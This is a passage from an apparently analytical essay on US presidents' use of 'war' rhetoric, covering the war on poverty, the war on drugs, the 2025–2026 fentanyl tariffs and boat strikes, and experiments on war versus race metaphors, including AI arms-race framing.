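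Members of Congress recognized how much power the bill would give the director. Representative Robert Griffin of Michigan told Shriver on the first day of hearings that it gave the director "a blank check". Shriver answered that concentrating the power in his office would at least make it easy to know whom to fire. Robert Taft Jr. of Ohio complained that the director had to consult only a local agency willing to go along, and that if he could not find one "he could create one". The formula was a concession to these critics.

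Southern Democrats won another limit, which let a governor veto a contract between the office and a private agency within thirty days of learning about it. Governors could not veto contracts with a city council or other public body, and mayors and county governments got no veto. The Senate passed the bill by 61 votes to 34 on 23 July, after two full days of debate, and the House passed it by 226 to 185 on 8 August.

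The governors' veto lasted about a year in its original form, and governors used it five times in that period. In May 1965 George Wallace of Alabama blocked a grant to a racially integrated programme in Birmingham. Congress, with a larger Democratic majority after the 1964 election, then let the director override a veto if he found that the grant served the purposes of the Act.

From 1965 to 1968 the Community Action Program received $2.64 billion in 1968 dollars. This was small compared with other federal spending but large compared with local budgets. In an average year it equalled more than a quarter of what all local governments had spent on welfare in 1962, and 83 of the counties that received grants had spent nothing on it that year.

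The money gave the office leverage over elected officials. When Governor John McKeithen of Louisiana chose segregationists to run his state's antipoverty programme, Shriver withheld the funds until McKeithen replaced them. In Mississippi, Congress had more leverage than the office. Senator John Stennis, chairman of the Appropriations Committee, objected to a preschool programme that offered a model for desegregation, and threatened to hold up the president's other legislation, including money for Vietnam. The administration cut the programme's funding.

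A president with this much discretion might be suspected of using it to buy votes, and Adam Clayton Powell, the Democratic chairman of the House committee in charge of the programme, complained of "giant fiestas of political patronage". Bailey and Duquette tested this suspicion using the office's records of grants to each county. Political factors, such as the closeness of the 1964 vote or a local congressman's seat on an important committee, explained no more than 1 per cent of the variation in spending. Poverty and the non-white share of the population explained more than all the other factors combined. The results suggest that the administration mostly used its discretion for the purposes it had announced, but they cannot rule out favours to particular politicians, because the whole model explained only 5 to 9 per cent of the variation within states.

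### Congress and the mayors respond

Mayors and governors objected to federally funded groups they did not control and that sometimes campaigned against them. Johnson agreed with the mayors. He had imagined community action as a city or school district sponsoring a project, as in the New Deal, and in August 1964 he told an aide that he would much rather have Chicago's mayor, Richard Daley, do it than the Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

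Congress reduced the office's freedom in stages. For 1967 Shriver sought $3.5 billion and the administration asked for $1.75 billion. Congress appropriated $1.6 billion and reserved much of it for particular programmes, which left less for local projects. It also fixed the poor's share of seats on local boards at one third. In 1967, after a summer of riots that many white Americans blamed on antipoverty workers, Representative Edith Green, an Oregon Democrat, won an amendment that let state and local governments designate the community action agency for their area. Public officials and representatives of business, labour and charities would fill the other two thirds of each board. The administration criticised the amendment in public, but its congressional staff supported it because they expected that Congress would otherwise dismantle the programme.

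The amendment did little to change who ran the agencies. Of 1,018 governments that gained the power to choose, 792 used it within a year, and 97 per cent of those kept the agency they had. Bailey and Duquette take this as evidence of local approval. Mayors may also no longer have needed the new power, since McKee notes that local governments had already begun appointing loyalists to the boards.

### Nixon tries to close the office

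By 1973 Congress was trying to continue the war on poverty against a president who was trying to end it. Richard Nixon had promised in his 1968 campaign to dismantle the Office of Economic Opportunity, and as president he moved many of its programmes to other departments. In September 1972 Congress passed amendments that directed the office to continue community action until June 1975, reserved at least $328.9 million a year for local projects and forbade the director to hand that work to another agency. Nixon signed them. A Senate committee had defended the 930 local agencies as "the very heart of the War on Poverty", using Johnson's phrase to protect the programme from his successor.

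On 29 January 1973 Nixon sent Congress a budget with no money for the office in the year beginning 1 July. The same day Howard Phillips, a conservative critic of the programme, ordered the local agencies to begin closing. They could spend their remaining grants only on shutting down. Nixon made Phillips acting director two days later. Employees' unions and several agencies sued, and on 11 April Judge William Jones (1973), in *Local 2677, American Fed. of Gov. Emp. v. Phillips*, ruled against Phillips on three grounds.

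The most important argument concerned the budget. Phillips argued that since the president had requested no more money, a responsible administrator should use what was left to wind up the programme. Jones replied that a president's budget is "nothing more than a proposal to the Congress". Congress had never passed the office's annual funding before the previous year's ran out, so on Phillips's reasoning every director since 1964 should have closed it. Any president could then end any programme by leaving it out of his budget, in effect a veto the Constitution does not give him. Jones started from the steel seizure case of 1952, though he did not think it settled the matter. Under Justice Jackson's test, Nixon's claim was as weak as Truman's had been.

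The second ground was that a president who wanted to abolish an agency had to send Congress a reorganisation plan, which either chamber could reject within sixty days. Nixon had sent none, and his authority to propose one had expired on 1 April. Finally, the 1972 amendments required the office to publish its instructions thirty days before they took effect, and Phillips had not done so. He argued that the rule did not apply in "emergency situations", but the judge found no such exception in the statute. The war on poverty thus produced a claim of emergency, but it came from the official who was trying to shut the programme down.

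Jones declared the closure orders void and told Phillips to send a copy of the judgment to every local agency. He did not order the government to spend money that Congress had not yet appropriated, so Congress could still have closed the office by not funding it. In a separate case brought by four senators, he ruled that Phillips was serving illegally because Nixon had never submitted his name for Senate confirmation. Phillips resigned in June, and the newspaper article *OEO head resigns* (1973) reported that the administration still intended to dismantle the office.

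The effort to dismantle the office partly succeeded by lawful means. The ruling still allowed Nixon to transfer programmes that Congress had not protected, and by the end of the year only a handful remained. In 1974 Congress replaced the office with a smaller agency, the Community Services Administration.

### Victory as a trap

The communication scholar David Zarefsky argues in *President Johnson's War on Poverty: Rhetoric and History* (1986) that the language that helped Johnson pass the programme later helped to undo it. In 1964 the war metaphor made poverty a common enemy, gave the bill urgency, and made opponents seem to be refusing to join a national effort. But people expect a total war to end in victory, and once Johnson had promised not to rest until the war was won, he could not easily present a modest improvement as a success.

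The first half of this argument is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. Johnson's opponents did struggle to avoid looking as if they favoured poverty. But Johnson also had a Democratic Congress, public sympathy after Kennedy's death and a talent for lobbying. Bailey and Duquette find that party was the best predictor of how members voted.

There is better evidence for the second half. The share of Americans in poverty fell from 19 per cent in 1964 to about 11 per cent in 1973, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M Study* (2014). Economic growth and higher Social Security payments contributed to the fall, so it doesn't show how much the office itself achieved, but a government could have presented it as a great success. Instead, The Nation's *No, We Don't Need a 'War' on Domestic Issues* recalls a saying that the war on poverty was over and "Poverty won." The promise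 also exposed Johnson to criticism from allies who wanted him to do more. In 1966 Robert Kennedy and other Senate liberals attacked him for underfunding the war on poverty, and senators backed an appropriation $746 million above his request. Johnson opposed the increase because he was paying for the war in Vietnam and feared inflation.

When Congress restricted the office in 1966 and 1967, the programme was only two or three years old, and the argument was about control rather than disappointment at the lack of victory. Green objected to paying people outside government to change the political structure and overturn the decisions of elected officials. Johnson said in a call in December 1968 that the programme meant "shoveling money through a bunch of half-baked organizations". Zarefsky's argument therefore explains the programme's reputation better than it explains the restrictions.

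### Who kept the war going

Davenport and Lloyd are right about how the war on poverty began. Johnson declared it before he had a plan, and his task force drafted the bill without Congress. Powell excluded Republicans from amending the bill in the House committee, where only nine of the 69 main witnesses opposed it. The Act also gave an official in the president's office discretion that Congress might have kept.

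They are wrong that Congress is "merely called upon to authorize the funding" in such wars. Congress wrote the formula and the governors' veto into the original Act. It later weakened the veto, reserved funds for programmes it preferred and decided who sat on local boards. Presidents did not sustain this war "on their own authority" either. Nixon wanted to end it, but a statute, a court and the programme's own employees and grant recipients prevented him. If Johnson had relied on a declared emergency, Nixon could have revoked it himself.

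The complaint that domestic wars never end is half true of the war on poverty. Ronald Reagan closed the Community Services Administration on 30 September 1981, but he did so under a budget act that Congress had passed. The act turned the agency's grants into payments to the states, which had lost influence in 1964. It reserved 90 per cent of the money for local organisations that kept the main features of community action, including boards on which the poor had seats.

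## The war on drugs

In September 1981, Ronald Reagan closed the last agency of the war on poverty. That same month, he told a meeting of police chiefs that drugs were part of a crime epidemic and promised to fight them abroad as well as at home. According to the Cato Institute's *U.S. Campaign Against International Narcotics Trafficking*, the speech began a "decidedly militant phase" of American drug policy.

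The war on drugs gives critics of war language their strongest case. Presidents have talked about drugs in military terms for more than fifty years, and federal powers have grown under both parties. Since September 2025, American forces have been killing people at sea whom the government accuses of smuggling drugs. But Congress granted most of the powers the executive held before 2025, and it passed the most important law before any president had declared a war on drugs.

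### The law that came before the declaration

The Controlled Substances Act of October 1970 is still the foundation of federal drug law. It sorts drugs into five schedules and attaches the heaviest penalties to Schedule I. The Attorney General can add a drug to a schedule, but must first ask the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation, and cannot go ahead if the secretary recommends against it. The Attorney General must also weigh eight factors, such as the drug's potential for abuse, and hear public comments. Anyone the decision harms can appeal to a court. Congress also dropped most of the mandatory minimum sentences in earlier drug laws, and Richard Nixon praised the change for giving judges more discretion.

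Nixon made his declaration eight months later, on 17 June 1971. In remarks that an anthology prints as *President Nixon Declares "War" on Drugs*, he called drug abuse "public enemy number one" and announced "a new, all-out offensive". In *Special Message to the Congress on Drug Abuse Prevention and Control*, issued the same day, Nixon (1971) wrote that the problem had "assumed the dimensions of a national emergency". He complained that much valuable time had been lost because Congress took fifteen months to pass the 1970 law. Time's *The New Public Enemy No. 1* reported that he had declared a "national emergency", but in law he had not. He issued no emergency proclamation and invoked no emergency statute. He asked Congress for legislation and another $155 million.

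Richard Nixon told Congress in March 1973 that his administration had "declared all-out, global war on the drug menace". That makes it hard to accept the claim in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Mythbusting the "War on Drugs"* that the phrase "war on drugs" was largely a media invention. The foundation has a better point about his policy, since he wanted $105 million of the new money in 1971 to go to treatment and rehabilitation.

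### Nixon's offices

Nixon (1971), in *Executive Order 11599*, set up a Special Action Office for Drug Abuse Prevention on the day he asked Congress to create it, citing only "the authority vested in me as President". Its director could set policy for all federal treatment and prevention programmes, and agencies had to comply as far as the law permitted. The order therefore gave the White House control over powers that the agencies already had, but created no new power over citizens. Congress established the office by statute nine months later. Nixon (1972), in his *Statement About the Drug Abuse Office and Treatment Act of 1972*, noted that both chambers had passed the bill unanimously.

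In January 1972 Nixon created his second office, the Office for Drug Abuse Law Enforcement, in the Justice Department through *Executive Order 11641* (1972). The only statute cited in the order concerns the pay grades of senior officials. Edward Jay Epstein points out in *Agency of Fear* that such an order, unlike a formal reorganisation plan, did not have to go to Congress. The head of the existing narcotics bureau had offered to make more street arrests if he could keep the work, but Nixon's aide Egil Krogh dismissed the offer as "too little, too late". The new office used special grand juries to pursue street-level heroin dealers. In April 1973 its agents broke into two family homes in Collinsville, Illinois, without warrants, and found no drugs. By then Nixon had added a third office, for narcotics intelligence, through *Executive Order 11676* (1972).

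Nixon then asked Congress to accept a permanent agency. His *Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 2 of 1973* is full of military language. He wanted a "single unified command", compared the existing agencies to a loose alliance facing a worldwide enemy, and quoted the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan on the concentration of force. But he sent Congress a formal reorganisation plan, a step he skipped when he tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity in the same weeks.

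Both chambers of Congress heard months of testimony, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) history, and neither rejected the plan. The DEA began on 1 July 1973, and Nixon's *Executive Order 11727* (1973) dealt with merging the enforcement and intelligence offices into it. Nixon had always meant the treatment office to be temporary, so it closed in 1975, while the DEA had no end date.

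### Powers Congress added in the 1980s

Since 1878 the Posse Comitatus Act has barred the Army from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. In December 1981 Congress allowed the armed forces to pass information to the police and lend them equipment and bases. A House committee explained in *Military Cooperation with Civilian Law Enforcement Officials* that some commanders were refusing even lawful requests because the 1878 Act was ambiguous. The bill also let military personnel operate equipment lent to drug agencies.

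Congress still required the Defense Department to keep soldiers out of searches and arrests. In its 1983 testimony, *Military Cooperation With Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies*, the congressional auditor GAO summarised the department's policy as helping civilian police as far as military readiness and the tradition of limiting direct military involvement allowed. Even so, according to *Posse Comitatus Revisited*, the law "opens the door" to extensive military involvement in policing.

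Some of the pressure to go further came from Congress. In May 1988 the House voted 385 to 23 to make the armed forces stop most drug smuggling by air and sea within 45 days. The Defense Department objected, and the final act instead made it the lead agency for detecting and tracking smugglers' planes and boats. The Coast Guard and police continued to make the arrests.

Congress also created a small emergency power over drugs, which does not require a presidential declaration. Adding a drug to a schedule usually took six to twelve months, and chemists used the interval to sell "designer drugs", slightly altered versions of banned substances. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General place a drug in Schedule I temporarily if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". He had to give thirty days' notice and consider only three of the usual eight factors, and the health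 secretary could not veto the decision, as he could in the ordinary procedure. The order lasted a year, or eighteen months if the Attorney General had begun the procedure for permanent scheduling, and nobody could appeal directly against it.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had a home laboratory for making a drug called Euphoria, which the DEA had banned only by temporary order. After their conviction, they argued that Congress had given away its power to define crimes. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them. In *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*, O'Connor (1991) wrote that the findings Congress required were a real limit on the Attorney General, and that a defendant could still challenge a temporary order at trial. The Toubys also objected that one official now decided both what was a crime and whom to prosecute for it. O'Connor replied that the separation of powers concerns the division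 of power among the three branches, not within one of them.

Congress doubled the time limits in 2012. In 2018 the DEA used this power to ban the chemical relatives of fentanyl as a class, and Congress kept extending the ban until making it permanent in July 2025.

Nixon asked for mandatory minimum sentences for heroin dealers in 1973. Congress adopted a much broader set in October 1986, a few months after the basketball player Len Bias died from cocaine. Anyone who sold five grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine faced at least five years in prison.

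### Reagan's directive and Clinton's emergency

The White House's *Narcotics and National Security*, a secret directive that Reagan signed on 8 April 1986, identified the international drug trade as a threat to national security, mainly because it could destabilise democratic allies. Reagan told the defence secretary and the Attorney General to seek whatever changes in statutes and regulations would let the armed forces support drug enforcement "more actively", including through intelligence, training, planning and help with interdiction. He cited no emergency statute, and by asking for changes in the law he acknowledged that he could not do everything alone.

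The directive is an odd case for securitization theory because it was secret and its first audience was government departments. By July, U.S. Army helicopters were carrying Bolivian police to raids on cocaine laboratories. *Narcotics Control and the Use of U.S. Military Personnel* (Perl, 1986), written by Congress's own researcher, could state only that Reagan had "reportedly" signed such a document.

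No president declared a national emergency over drug traffickers until 21 October 1995, when Clinton issued *Executive Order 12978* (1995) against traffickers "centered in Colombia". The order used IEEPA, which requires a threat from abroad, to freeze the property of the foreigners on an attached list. According to Clinton's renewal notice, *Continuation of Emergency With Respect to Significant Narcotics Traffickers Centered in Colombia* (1999), the order also applied to people whom officials later found to be helping the traffickers.

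In 1999 Congress created a similar programme that covers traffickers worldwide and needs no declared emergency, but Clinton kept the older one. The White House told Congress that the two were independent. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Narcotics Traffickers* (2020) records another renewal of the Colombian emergency, by then twenty-five years old.

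Until 2025, presidents acting alone had mostly reorganised and redirected the government. They created offices, ranked drugs among the threats to national security and told the armed forces to do more within the law. The powers to ban a drug, imprison a dealer, lend a helicopter to the police and freeze a bank account all came from acts of Congress. Davenport and Lloyd's claim that rhetorical wars strengthen the executive and never end fits this history well, but their picture of presidents pushing Congress aside does not, because members often wanted the executive to do more.

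### Governing through crime

Jonathan Simon, a law professor at Berkeley, tries to explain this willingness in *Governing Through Crime* (2007). He argues that after New Deal politics lost its authority in the 1960s, American leaders needed a new way to show that government could protect people, and found it in fighting crime. Legislators began to treat the crime victim as the typical citizen, as earlier generations had treated the farmer or the industrial worker. Presidents and governors modelled themselves on the prosecutor, who speaks for victims, and distrusted judges. Schools, employers and families then took up the same habits of suspicion and punishment.

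Simon accepts that every state must govern crime. He objects to governing *through* crime, which happens when people use crime to justify things they want for other reasons, or treat different problems as if they were crimes. On his account, power moves towards the executive in a way that a count of statutes and orders would miss. Congress wrote the 1986 sentencing law, for example, but when the charge fixes the minimum sentence, the prosecutor who chooses the charge takes over much of the judge's discretion. The temporary scheduling power, which worried the Toubys because a prosecutor held it, also fits the argument.

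Other scholars have found the argument too simple. Reported violent crime per head more than quadrupled between 1960 and 1991, so politicians did not invent all of voters' reasons to be afraid. James Forman Jr. showed in *Locking Up Our Own* (2017) that many Black officials and residents in Washington, D.C. supported harsh drug laws because drugs were wrecking their neighbourhoods. John Pfaff pointed out in *Locked In* (2017) that most American prisoners are in state prisons, and that only about 16 per cent of state prisoners were serving time for drug offences. A president's war on drugs therefore cannot account for most of the growth in imprisonment. But Pfaff blames prosecutors for much of that growth, which supports part of Simon's argument.

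Simon's most useful point is his explanation of why this rhetorical war left more coercive power behind than the war on poverty did. The poverty programme gave officials money to spend and had recipients who defended it, whereas the drug war gave officials power over people whom few politicians wanted to defend. Nixon also launched a war on cancer in 1971, with a major act of Congress, but it did not lead to anyone's imprisonment.

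### The fentanyl tariffs

On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over drug cartels and ordered officials to begin designating them as terrorist organisations. The State Department designated eight groups a month later, including the Sinaloa cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. A 1996 statute provides the main power to designate groups. Designation under it leads to frozen assets and immigration bans and makes it a crime to give a group material support, but it does not authorise the use of force.

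In February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, saying that they were letting drugs into the United States. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs* quotes a White House fact sheet on the influx of "poisonous fentanyl". Trump set the rates at 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods, and raised the Chinese rate to 20 per cent a month later. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls these the "trafficking tariffs", to distinguish them from the "worldwide tariffs" that he justified by trade deficits.

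Both sets of tariffs reached the Supreme Court together. The challengers included small businesses and twelve states. The government relied on IEEPA's permission to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, which Trump read as permission to tax it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that these words "cannot bear such weight". A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things that a president may do, including blocking and prohibiting transactions, and none of them raises revenue. In the law's almost fifty years, no earlier president had read it as authorizing tariffs.

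The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also applied the doctrine, and rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. There is therefore no majority ruling on how the doctrine applies to emergency statutes.

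War language did not help the government here. Its lawyers conceded that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, and they did not defend the tariffs as an exercise of war powers. Roberts remarked that the United States "is not at war with every nation in the world". The Court did not consider whether fentanyl was really an emergency.

The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant", which seems right. It ended the fentanyl tariffs but did not affect the president's power to freeze traffickers' property. It affected more than $130 billion the government had already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and within hours the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a 1974 trade law. The legal reason for the tariffs was now the balance of payments instead of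 drugs, and the law caps the rate at 15 per cent and limits the tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

### The strikes on boats

For decades the Coast Guard had stopped suspected smuggling boats, seized the drugs and arrested the crews. On 2 September 2025 the armed forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean instead, and Trump announced that eleven people had died. About a month later, the administration notified Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels it had designated, and that people working for them were "unlawful combatants".

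The legality of the killings depends on this claim. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate danger. Outside armed conflict, officers may generally use lethal force only to prevent an imminent threat to life, and a smuggler is entitled to a trial.

The administration's defenders say the cartels' drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that the groups are armed, organised and rich. They also say presidents of both parties have ordered limited strikes abroad without a vote in Congress. Critics reply that under international law an armed conflict exists only when there is sustained fighting between organised forces, and that selling a deadly product is not an armed attack. The choice of targets also weakens the administration's case, because most fentanyl enters overland from Mexico, while boats in the Caribbean mainly carry cocaine.

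Outsiders can hardly check the claims about particular boats. After a strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people, Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America, called the dead "narco-terrorists". It did not give their names, their nationalities or the exact location, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), which counted the strike as the 73rd disclosed attack. Another strike on 5 December killed two people. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reported that the strikes had killed at least 248 people since September 2025. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported that doubts about their legality persisted.

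Congress has neither authorised nor stopped the campaign. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end the strikes, and in December the House rejected a similar one by 216 to 210. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorised "hostilities" after sixty days, with a possible thirty-day extension. The Justice Department told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities, because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same people are combatants in an armed conflict.

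Under Justice Jackson's test from the steel seizure case, the president's position is in the zone of twilight at best, because a failed resolution is not an authorisation. But the strikes are harder to challenge in court than the tariffs were, because they kill foreigners before anyone can sue, while American importers paid the tariffs and could sue over them. Relatives of two Trinidadian men who died in October 2025 brought a claim for damages in January 2026. By December 2026, no court had halted the strikes.

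The administration has also kept using the language of crime when that was more convenient. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Officials described the operation as an arrest with military support. Simon's idea of the president as prosecutor fits that episode better than the idea of a commander in chief at war, although the operation needed the president to act in both roles.

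### The authorisation of 2001

The war on terror began with attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people, and al-Qaeda had a leadership, training camps and a declared intention to attack again. The war's name was also vague, and critics complained that nobody can defeat a tactic. George W. Bush went to Congress within days. The resolution he signed on 18 September 2001 allowed "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who had planned or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. It passed the Senate 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1.

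Congress also refused to let Bush use force to pre-empt future terrorism in general, as the White House draft proposed, and limited the resolution to the attacks of 11 September. The limit weakened as four presidents interpreted the resolution to cover groups that had not existed in 2001, but they still had to argue that each group was connected to the original enemy. The resolution also gave the Supreme Court a text to interpret. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court accepted that the resolution allowed the detention of enemy fighters, but held that an American citizen could contest his detention before a neutral decision-maker.

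Drug cartels had no part in the attacks of 2001, so the resolution does not cover them. Designating them as terrorists does not change this, because Congress authorised force against the perpetrators of those attacks, not against every designated group. The boat strikes have been described in the language of the war on terror, but they lack its legal basis.

### What changed in 2025

The old rhetoric alone cannot explain the change, because it dated back to Nixon. The government could also drop the rhetoric and keep the powers. In 2009 Barack Obama's drug policy director, Gil Kerlikowske, said he wanted to stop talking about a war on drugs, but the Controlled Substances Act, the DEA and the Colombian emergency all remained in place.

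Fifty years of drug war did give the government an apparatus for tracking smugglers' boats. Congress assigned that job to the Defense Department in 1988, and the government could not have begun sinking boats so quickly if Southern Command had not already been tracking them. The public had also heard for decades that traffickers were an enemy, though nobody has measured how much this helped the administration.

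Designating the cartels as terrorists gave the government a more definite enemy than "drugs". The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia, a guerrilla army partly financed by cocaine, was also on the State Department's terrorist list, from 1997 to 2021. Presidents sent Colombia money, helicopters and trainers to fight it, but none of them claimed that the designation let American forces kill the crews of its drug boats.

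The best evidence points to the administration's view of its own powers. Earlier governments used the same rhetoric of war but interpreted their legal powers differently. In 1994 the Justice Department concluded that American officials might be committing a crime if they gave Colombia and Peru intelligence for shooting down suspected drug planes. The Clinton administration suspended the help and went to Congress, which passed a conditional exemption. George H. W. Bush invaded Panama in 1989 and brought its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to trial for drug trafficking, but he also cited attacks on American servicemen and the defence of the Panama Canal treaties, and he did not claim a standing armed conflict with smugglers.

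Trump's first term is an even closer comparison, since the president was the same. In 2019 he said he would designate the Mexican cartels as terrorists, then held off at the request of Mexico's president. Mark Esper, his defence secretary at the time, wrote in a memoir that he objected when Trump asked in 2020 about firing missiles at drug laboratories in Mexico. Trump evidently wanted to use force before the 2025 designations, but by 2025 he had officials and lawyers who were prepared to say that he could.

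If that is right, the drug war's newest powers may also be the easiest to end. No statute requires the boat strikes, and another president could stop them with a single order. The scheduling system and the mandatory sentences would remain until Congress changed them.

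## Do "war" and "race" affect listeners in the same way?

The older campaigns cannot show what the word "war" contributed, because each president who used it also had a particular Congress, crisis and set of statutes. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording in experiments by giving randomly assigned groups the same text with a few words changed and comparing their answers.

Whether the results support the critics of rhetorical war depends on what the researchers asked. War language might make a problem seem more urgent, or it might win support for a particular policy, such as a ban or a subsidy. The complaint that presidents push Congress aside holds only if listeners also accept that the executive may act without the legislature. Securitization theory has a similar condition, that an audience must accept extraordinary measures. A person can believe that climate change is an emergency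 and still want Congress to vote on every measure against it.

### War and race in the climate experiments

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, compared the two words directly. They gave people a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another a race against it, and a third called it an issue. They also varied whether the targets lay in the near or distant future. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, 3,000 Americans read the fictional articles online. In the war version the United States sought to "combat" excessive energy use, and in the race version to "go after" it.

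Regardless of the deadline, readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. They also agreed more strongly that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so "race" may have made the problem sound less pressing than no metaphor. The gap between "war" and "race" is therefore larger than the gap between either word and plain language. With 3,000 readers, even a small difference can be statistically reliable, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance in politics.

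The researchers suggest that war makes people want to avoid losing because it brings to mind death, destruction and the consequences of defeat. Coming second in a race is usually survivable. But the race in these articles was against climate change, and no other country could win it. A race with China may sound more threatening, so the climate results are not enough to show that "race" is the calmer word when the subject is AI.

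The questions also did not measure support for government power, since somebody who offers to save energy at home has not agreed to give the president any new authority. Alarm may not even lead people to support a policy. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, adapted the war article and tested it against a plain version on 63 liberal Democrats and 63 conservative Republicans. The war version made both groups more afraid, especially the Republicans, but not angrier. It changed attitudes to climate action mainly among Democrats. The sample is small, but the result fits Carter's experience with energy, which showed that a president can worry people without persuading them.

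Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau later reviewed the wider research and did not judge war metaphors good or bad in general. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) summarises their position: such metaphors convey an urgent, negative tone that gets attention and motivates people, but the outcome depends on the context. Cancer is the best-studied example of the metaphor backfiring. When researchers described treatment as a battle, people expected it to be harder and became more fatalistic, and some were less willing to take steps to prevent the disease.

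### Crime and COVID-19

Panzeri and colleagues also recount an older dispute about metaphors for crime. Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky told some readers that crime was a beast attacking a city and others that it was a virus infecting it. The "beast" readers leaned towards more policing and the "virus" readers towards social reform. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers then ran four similar experiments that included a version without a metaphor, and in two of them they also asked people's preferences beforehand. They found no effect of the metaphor. Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime in a city, regardless of the wording.

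News about drugs and crime may have fueled the drug war about as much without the language of war, which is a serious problem for anyone who attributes the drug war's growth to that language. Similarly, a report that China has built a powerful new AI model might alarm Americans whether or not anybody calls the competition a race.

The pandemic gave researchers a chance to test war language on measures that restricted people's freedom. In June 2020, just after Italy's first lockdown, Panzeri and colleagues gave 202 Italians six short texts on matters such as vaccine distribution, contact-tracing apps and hospital equipment. About half read versions with four to six war expressions in each text. After each text, all participants chose three statements from a list of six, half of which fitted a wartime outlook. Each wartime statement they chose scored one point, so the highest possible score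 was 18.

The war group scored 3.37 on average and the neutral group 3.04, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .25). The difference is about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and an experiment with 202 people would usually miss a true effect that small. The result is therefore good evidence only against a large effect. The volunteers were also fairly young and leaned left. They had heard politicians call the pandemic a war for months, so a few more military words may have had little further effect.

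The war texts seemed to affect some readers more than others. Among those who read them, people further to the right politically chose more of the wartime statements, as did people who relied more on social media and independent news channels. Neither pattern appeared in the neutral group, where people who approved of their regional governor chose more wartime statements. Panzeri and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, so the patterns still need to be tested in further experiments.

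Schnepf and Christmann (2022) used a stricter comparison in *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!* In three experiments with 1,114 people in Germany and the United States, they compared military words such as "war" with words that were about as negative but less military, such as "struggle". They found only limited evidence that the military words increased people's sense of threat or their support for restrictive COVID-19 policies. In the climate experiments, "war" was both more military and more negative than "race" or "issue". If negative tone explains most of the effect in those experiments, a president could produce a similar effect without mentioning war.

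### Arms-race messages about AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arms-race messages on Americans before most people had used a chatbot. They published the results in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report by a research centre then at Oxford University. All 2,000 respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. Three of the four groups then read a short news article:

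- A senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appealed for AI to serve all people, in an article that gave the same warning about war.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether people agreed with investing more in military AI, even if it made the arms race worse, and with cooperating with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to one question barely predicted their answers to the other.

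Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The official's call to stay ahead of China changed little, possibly because everyone, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was under way, so the call added nothing new. Because all the groups had read this, the experiment cannot measure the effect of the term "arms race" itself. It does show that spelling out the danger of an arms race can reduce support for military spending.

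Later experiments have mostly concerned weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint, surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Support for these weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them, but competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Like Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, people apparently wanted their country both to keep up and to accept limits.

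It is less clear that the kind of enemy matters. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and found no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons.

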